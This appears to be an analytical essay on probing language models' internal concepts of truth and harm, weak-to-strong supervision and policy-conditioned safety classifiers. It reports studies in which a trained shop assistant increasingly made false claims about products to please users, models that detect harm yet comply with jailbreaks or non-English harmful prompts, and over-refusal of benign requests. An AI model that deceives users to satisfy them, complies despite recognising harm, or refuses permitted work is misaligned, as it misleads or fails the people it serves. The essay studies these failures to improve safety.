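The best-known example involving truth is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. A probe on a single attention head distinguished truthful answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, but only 31.6% of the model's own answers were truthful. Li and colleagues describe the gap as 40%, though these two figures are about 52 points apart.

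The figures also have different baselines. The dataset has an average of 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that called everything false would score about 56%, while a model writing its own answers has no comparable baseline. Ranking the answers allows a fairer comparison. LLaMA gave the truthful option the highest probability on 25.7% of the questions. If the probe's scores for truthful and false answers form bell curves of equal width, a probe with 83.3% accuracy would rank a truthful answer above four false ones about 77% of the time, so the gap was still large by this rough estimate.

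The gap was harder to close than to measure. Shifting activations along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised the share of truthful answers to 45.1%. The probe's direction raised it only to 36.3%, and a random direction to 32.3%. As in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the direction that classified well was not the best one for changing the output.

Two years later, in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared probes with output-based scores by measuring how often each ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. They had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. A linear probe did better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3. For 9% of the questions,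 the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions covering the same four relations, such as who wrote a book, and the output scores had no such training, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned from the labels.

In small models, much of what looks like hidden knowledge can be the result of a badly placed cutoff. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. An internal probe had an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.89, because the model generally favored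 "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Shifting the cutoff by a single number, fitted on arguments with other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by moving the scores back toward the original cutoff.

At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only about 0.01. The 8B model still got only 85% right in free text, largely because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no." In a separate test where models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. These models are small and the logic problems artificial, but the results are a reason to compare any probe with the output scores before concluding that a model encodes knowledge that its answers don't show.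 Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison. They compared rankings within each question, so a misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap they found between probe and output scores.

A misplaced cutoff should be easy to correct with weak labels, because random label errors don't change which cutoff scores best. So a large improvement from weak labels may come only from correcting the cutoff, in which case it would be poor evidence that labels can make a concept affect behavior it didn't affect before.

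The gap also arises partly because checking a fact is easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models consistently learn to verify a fact before they can generate it, and that the ability to verify survives later training better than the ability to generate. After an update, a model may accept both the old answer and the new one as correct.

Reasoning models still have this problem. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes for whether a model recognizes that a math problem has no solution and another for whether it says so. The two agreed less when the model invented an answer than when it declined to give one, and this difference was larger in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues instead that models often lack any internal signal separating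 what they know from what they don't. It cites work in which training models to confess deliberate violations didn't teach them to report hallucinations. When that signal is missing, Encoding fails and elicitation would not help.

### Detecting harm without refusing

A model can also detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, and Kompella and Mahajan found it across languages. Sarvam-30B's harm direction barely varied between languages, but its refusals were much less consistent. They saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

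They conclude that the difference does not come from a failure to detect harm. This is probably a little too strong, because Sarvam's harm signal was 50 to 70% larger in English and probes were about 7 points more accurate there. Still, the signal could have produced more refusals than it did. A push along the harm direction only about a quarter as large as the activations restored most of the missing refusals. Added at layer 8, the push made the model refuse 93% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with 29% at layer 14. A probe might detect harm at a layer too late for the signal to affect the decision.

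In Reblitz-Richardson's swapping experiment on OLMo-3, a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full swap's effect on refusal, more than all sixteen moral directions together (24%). Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while much of the moral information the model uses to judge an act has little influence on whether it refuses.

OLMo's training history is consistent with this. Its moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, but its refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the base model, so that direction formed mostly during safety training. In one test of harmful intent, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, while Llama-3.1, in which refusal draws on broader moral information, refused about 90%. This difference would be expected if using more of the encoded information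 made refusal more reliable, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

In reasoning models, an encoded concept can also affect behavior through the text the model writes. In one test, Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that the request was suspicious, and the model refused all seven harmless requests. Opposite arguments led it to comply with some requests it had refused. A probe on the original request would miss what happens during this reasoning.

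### Training a classifier

The Use premise is easy for a classifier to satisfy. When a developer trains a new output to score harm, the training connects that output to whatever the activations encode, whether or not the model previously used the concept. The same is true of a reward model. Most weak-to-strong experiments on safety traits, including Le and colleagues' experiments on harmlessness, use classifiers or reward models, so they provide little evidence about how a student trained on weak labels would itself behave.

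A classifier must still detect harm rather than the wording that usually accompanies it. *False Sense of Security* tested this by having GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts and on ordinary instructions flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes accepted 83 to 100% of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words.

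The paper concludes that the probes learned sentence patterns and trigger words, which seems right. Its results are much weaker evidence that the models don't represent harm. Every training prompt from the harmful set was harmful, so the prompts' typical phrasing predicted the label about as well as their meaning did. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs remove most of this ambiguity, but only if the supervisor labels them correctly.

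### Training a model's own conduct

A concept changes how a model behaves only if it influences the words the model produces throughout the reply. Weak labels may reward a model for reaching the same score without using the concept.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop where users could see only prices, while the assistant sometimes had information about a product's features. Training the assistant for immediate user satisfaction is a form of weak supervision, since users can't tell at the time whether its claims are accurate. When its information showed that a product lacked the desired feature, a Llama-3-8B assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When its information didn't cover the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

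Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features, and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. Those probabilities changed less in training than the model's claims did, so they argue that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true. A probe would have helped, because multiple-choice probabilities are also outputs and training could have shifted them too. Even so, this is close to the failure that the Use premise rules out, because the truth was available to the model but influenced what it said less than what pleased the user did.

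Training on labels may change a classifier's judgments more readily than a model's conduct. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the labels always favored the harmful reply. They also used these pairs for preference training on Llama and Qwen, the language models underlying the reward models. After training, the reward models preferred harmful advice in 88 to 98% of test pairs across eight subjects, up from about zero. The share of pairs in which Llama gave the harmful reply a higher average likelihood rose from 25% to between 67 and 71%, while Qwen's share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. A grader found no misaligned replies among 800 that the preference-trained models wrote to open-ended questions.

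Some of this contrast comes from the choice of questions. The open-ended questions covered topics such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On reply pairs written for these questions, the Llama reward model preferred the harmful reply only 17% or 37% of the time, depending on its training data. The likelihood of a given reply is also a different measure from a reward score. Unlike weak labels, which are usually right, these labels were always wrong. If the pattern holds for weak labels too, a PGR measured on a reward model would overstate how much the same labels improve a model's behavior.

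A model can also learn the preferences it is trained on without becoming safer. *More is Less* (2025) compared training pairs whose better reply came from GPT-4o with pairs whose replies both came from the model being trained. It found no simple relationship between how well a linear classifier could separate better replies from worse ones and how safe the trained model was. Replies that are easy to separate may differ in style, in which case a model can learn to prefer the better ones based on style rather than harm.

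Training that changes a model's conduct may also alter its concept of harm, although the harm signal in Zhao and colleagues' models mostly survived such training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful coding tasks cut the probability that a reply began with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 and rotated the harm directions by an average of 54 degrees. A defense that preserved refusals reduced the rotation to 20 degrees, although it did not target the directions. These angles don't show whether harm became harder to detect, since a new probe might have found the rotated direction just as easily. A probe fitted before the training might miss it, so developers who monitor a model with a probe should refit and retest it after any training that changes the model's conduct.

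## Harmlessness as a written policy and harm as a learned concept

The Match premise is that the model's concept of harm is the right one for the developer's purpose. It can fail even if weak labels select that concept and the concept governs what the model writes. The premise is harder to satisfy for harm than for truth. Paris is in France no matter who asks, but whether a chatbot should give a particular answer depends on the provider's rules, the user, the setting and the law.

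Suppose a campaign volunteer asks for a message to persuade retired voters to support a new bus line. Two providers might agree that the message hurts nobody but have different rules about it. One could allow it as ordinary political speech, while the other could forbid all targeted campaign material because it doesn't want its model to mass-produce such material.

Suppose a user asks how attackers got in through a well-known software flaw that was fixed years ago. A company that trains security staff needs its model to explain this in detail, but a homework helper for twelve-year-olds could reasonably decline.

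The law matters when a user asks which cannabis products people take to help them sleep. A licensed Canadian shop's chatbot should answer, but a provider with users in countries that imprison people for possession might forbid the topic.

In each case, one policy could allow exactly the same answer that another forbids. A classifier that reads only the conversation therefore can't always determine which policy applies. If 70% of the chatbots that receive the cannabis question should answer it and 30% shouldn't, such a classifier can't be right more than 70% of the time on that question, however well it represents harm.

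Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, write this dependence as a formula for images:

z = f_p(A(x))

A(x) lists facts about image x, such as whether it shows nudity and whether the context is medical. Policy p applies the rule f_p to those facts to produce z, the decision to block or pass. A medical policy can pass an image that a family policy blocks, although A(x) is the same for both. Pretraining could plausibly teach a model the facts in A(x), but it can't teach it which policy a developer will choose.

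### Natural abstractions

One reason to expect a match anyway is Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis. Most details of any part of the world make no difference far away. The positions of individual air molecules in a tire don't affect how the car handles, but the pressure does. If X is the full state of the tire, Y is something distant from it and f(X) is a short summary of X, then f is a good abstraction when

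P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

Wentworth hypothesizes that there are many short summaries of the world like this, that they include most everyday human concepts, and that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

Injury fits this description well. A serious injury has consequences for hospitals, families, courts and newspapers, so representing it should help a model predict a lot of text. Kompella and Mahajan also found that Sarvam-30B has nearly the same harm direction in every language they tested, which is mildly encouraging.

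A chatbot's response isn't itself an injury, so somebody deciding whether it is too harmful to give has to weigh the chance of misuse, how much the response adds to what a search engine would show, and the downside of refusing honest users. People who agree on all the facts can weigh these differently. Policies also contain rules about matters such as copyright and the company's reputation, which have little to do with injury.

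A natural concept may not have a natural boundary. Nearly everyone knows what a tree is, but a city that restricts cutting down trees still has to specify how wide a trunk must be for the rule to apply. The hypothesis is plausible for severe physical harm, but much less plausible for the full range of what a provider's policy covers.

### When perfect selection gives a PGR of 0.5

A mismatch between the learned concept and the policy can look like a failure of elicitation. All the figures in this example are invented. A strong model's concept of harm agrees with the written policy on 85% of test cases. The weak supervisor scores 78% against the policy, and the strong ceiling, trained on correct policy labels, scores 92%. If the weak labels select the learned concept perfectly, the student scores 85%, so

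PGR = (85 − 78) / (92 − 78) = 0.5

The student has fully recovered the concept the model learned in pretraining. The ceiling model scores seven points higher because it also learned some of the policy from its correct labels.

A better supervisor makes the result look worse, even though the student is the same in every row:

| Supervisor's accuracy (invented) | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
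| 70% | 85% | 92% | 0.68 |
| 78% | 85% | 92% | 0.50 |
| 84% | 85% | 92% | 0.13 |
| 88% | 85% | 92% | −0.75 |

PGR alone can't distinguish a mismatch between the concept and the policy from poor elicitation, but the pattern of errors can. If the concept and the policy agree on 850 of 1,000 test cases, a student that applies the concept perfectly gets those 850 right and the other 150 wrong. A student that applies both imperfectly might get 85% of each group right, for the same total score. A developer could check by having annotators label each case twice, once using the policy and once using their own sense of harm. The second set of labels would only approximate the model's concept, but if the student is much less accurate on the cases where the two labels differ, that would still suggest a mismatch.

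The PGR of 0.5 isn't a hard limit either, because weak labels can contain some information about the policy. If the supervisor follows the policy on 90 of the 150 disputed cases, most of its labels there match the policy, and a student trained on enough of them could learn some of the exceptions and score above 85%. If it follows the policy on only 45, most of its labels there match the ordinary concept. The supervisor's overall accuracy could be 78% in either case, so its accuracy on the disputed cases matters more for teaching the policy.

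### The standards behind the labels

Whether a mismatch explains any of the published shortfalls depends on the standards used to assign the test labels. Le and colleagues note that their preference datasets may differ in annotation protocols and preference policies, and that their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences from those of others, such as response style. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful in its harmlessness data, while PKU-SafeRLHF uses a list of 19 categories of harm. RAIL's responsible-AI criteria cover more than harm.

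Different procedures can produce the same answers. One of Le and colleagues' models, trained only on RAIL's labels, matched about 96% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels, so the two standards must be almost the same on those comparisons, and a mismatch between them can't explain much.

No model matched more than about 73% of the test labels in Anthropic's data. Random mistakes could explain this, but so could differences in the crowdworkers' standards. Suppose half of them follow one standard and half another, and the two standards disagree on 40% of comparisons. A model that had learned either standard perfectly would match only 80% of the labels. Asking the same people to label the same comparisons again would help separate the two explanations, since random mistakes would often change and a person's standards mostly wouldn't.

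Annotation instructions can even reverse how chatbots rank on harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues trained one chatbot with a reward model based only on what was best for humanity, without helpfulness data, and it became increasingly evasive. Crowdworkers who compared chatbots for harmlessness were told to penalize evasion when both replies were harmless, and their ratings of this chatbot fell late in training. But it appeared to be the most harmless of the three chatbots tested on an automatic score that rated how harmful a conversation was from 0 to 4. A student that had perfectly learned harmlessness as the automatic score measures it could do badly when rated under the crowdworkers' instructions.

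A model that refuses prompts in a test of exaggerated refusal, such as the XSTest prompts that Tsatsos used, could be misjudging harm or following a stricter policy than the test assumes. No sensible policy forbids explaining how to kill a Python process, so a model that refuses has probably confused harm with alarming words. But XSTest also treats questions about violent historical events as safe, and a history app for young children might reasonably decline some of those. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) lists over-refusal among the risks of relying on a model's built-in safety training, along with the vagueness of its underlying principles and organizations' lack of control over them.

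None of the three harmlessness datasets uses a particular company's policy as its standard, so a mismatch with a written policy is a weak explanation for their PGR figures. Such a mismatch could matter a lot for a developer's own data.

### One principle or many

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues tested how well a broad concept works without a detailed policy. They trained preference models on data labeled by a model that followed written principles. In one version, the principles targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. In another, there were nine principles that all amounted to doing what is best for humanity.

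One comparison used the same questions and responses and varied only the principles. The specific principles worked slightly better on the traits they targeted, but the general ones worked better on crowdworkers' comparisons of ordinary harmlessness. The largest preference model trained on the general principles with a wider range of questions had no training data targeting conventional harm, yet it detected such harm better than a model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that a model can apply a broad concept of harm that nobody has spelled out for it.

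With the general principles, the preference models did worst on a stated desire for self-identity, choosing the intended answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is more weakly connected to what is good for humanity. The developers wanted their chatbot to avoid something that the broad concept barely covered, a small example of the mismatch in the calculation.

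But the harmlessness test consisted mostly of clear cases, so it probably left out most cases where reasonable policies differ. Kundu and colleagues conclude that detailed principles still give finer control over specific harms. They also see a drawback in relying on one short principle, because it leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

### When the policy changes

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the spec now follows five values, including minimizing harm. The revision also adjusts some default behaviors, and OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

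Publishing a document doesn't change a model's weights. Any harm direction in a model already in use was the same on October 30 as on October 28, although the standard for the model's behavior had changed. A classifier trained on labels that followed the old Spec would keep applying the old standard until somebody retrained it.

In this case the difference is probably small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, with the same red lines. One change moved the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. Whether a side effect is acceptable may therefore depend on what the user has said, although Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus that this changes nothing in practice.

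Larger revisions could cause more trouble for a learned concept. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system for changing policies, notes that a policy change can add new labels, move the boundary of an existing label, or change which outcome a kind of content leads to. If a provider becomes stricter about everything, the developer may only have to move a threshold on the existing harm direction. But if the provider bans targeted campaign messages, no threshold on that direction will work. The model may well represent campaign messages, but training on the old labels did not teach it to connect them with refusal.

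### Putting the policy in the prompt

One reply is that a model's concept of harm doesn't need to contain the policy, because the developer can keep the broad concept and show the model the policy when it makes a decision.

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight classifiers that read a written policy along with the content and reason about how it applies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier has to infer the policy only from labeled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

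OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model judged a text correctly under every policy it was given in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was based on. If each test involved five policies and errors were independent, this would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, so labels apparently contain information about how to apply a policy that is missing from its text.

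The main risk is that a model reads the policy but still judges by its general concept of harm. Song and colleagues tested this with 2,000 combinations of images and policies. Of the 265 images, 262 appeared with both policies that allow them and policies that forbid them. Their policy-shift score gives credit only if a model handles these changes in policy correctly. The table compares it with F1, a standard score that combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

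| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has about the same F1 as GPT-5.4 but a much lower policy-shift score. F1 can be misleading because a model that blocked everything would score about 67 if half the combinations were violations. Larger models generally handled policy changes better, and letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering also helped, so the newest models may do better.

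PolicyShiftGuard, in the last row, is Song and colleagues' own model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs that showed the same image under two different policies, and penalized the model unless it rated the image clearly less safe under the policy that forbade the image. Its accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on, close to people's 88%. On new policy definitions, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 90% for people.

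Text classifiers have the same weakness. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to read policies, did so only 36% of the time. With every rule removed, the models called nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard was responding at least partly to the prompt. It may flag whatever looks bad whenever the prompt contains a list of rules. Tests like *SafePyramid* (2026), which requires models to name every rule that a conversation breaks, could help catch verdicts that are right for the wrong reason.

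A broad concept of harm and a clear written policy may be enough for a strong reasoning model, but small classifiers aren't reliable enough yet. The broad concept is also useful in situations the policy doesn't cover, and OpenAI cites the need for good judgment in such situations as a reason for its new Spec.

Under this approach, weak labels have to elicit the concept "breaks a rule in this policy" rather than "harmful." The student could learn harm in general instead, because the two concepts give the same answer whenever the policy follows common sense. The labels therefore have to distinguish them in the remaining cases, and a supervisor like DynaGuard would get most of those wrong. After a change that made a text acceptable, it would still label the text unsafe 64% of the time, and more labels of this kind would push the student further toward the general concept of harm.

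Song and colleagues avoid this problem by having three vision-language models label simple facts about each image and a program apply the policy's rules to those facts, so no supervisor has to give the verdict. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, although they may share some mistakes. A developer could use weak labels for text in the same way, by asking a weak supervisor whether an answer names a private person and having a program decide whether that is allowed. This works only for rules that a program can apply, which could include "don't name private individuals" but not "don't help with anything seriously harmful".

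A model that has a direction for harm may not have one for "breaks a rule in this policy." Researchers could test for the rule-breaking direction by showing a model the same conversation under two policies, one that allows the answer and one that forbids it, and training a probe to tell the two cases apart. The probe would have to work on policies it had not seen, since otherwise it could learn to recognize the stricter wording instead.
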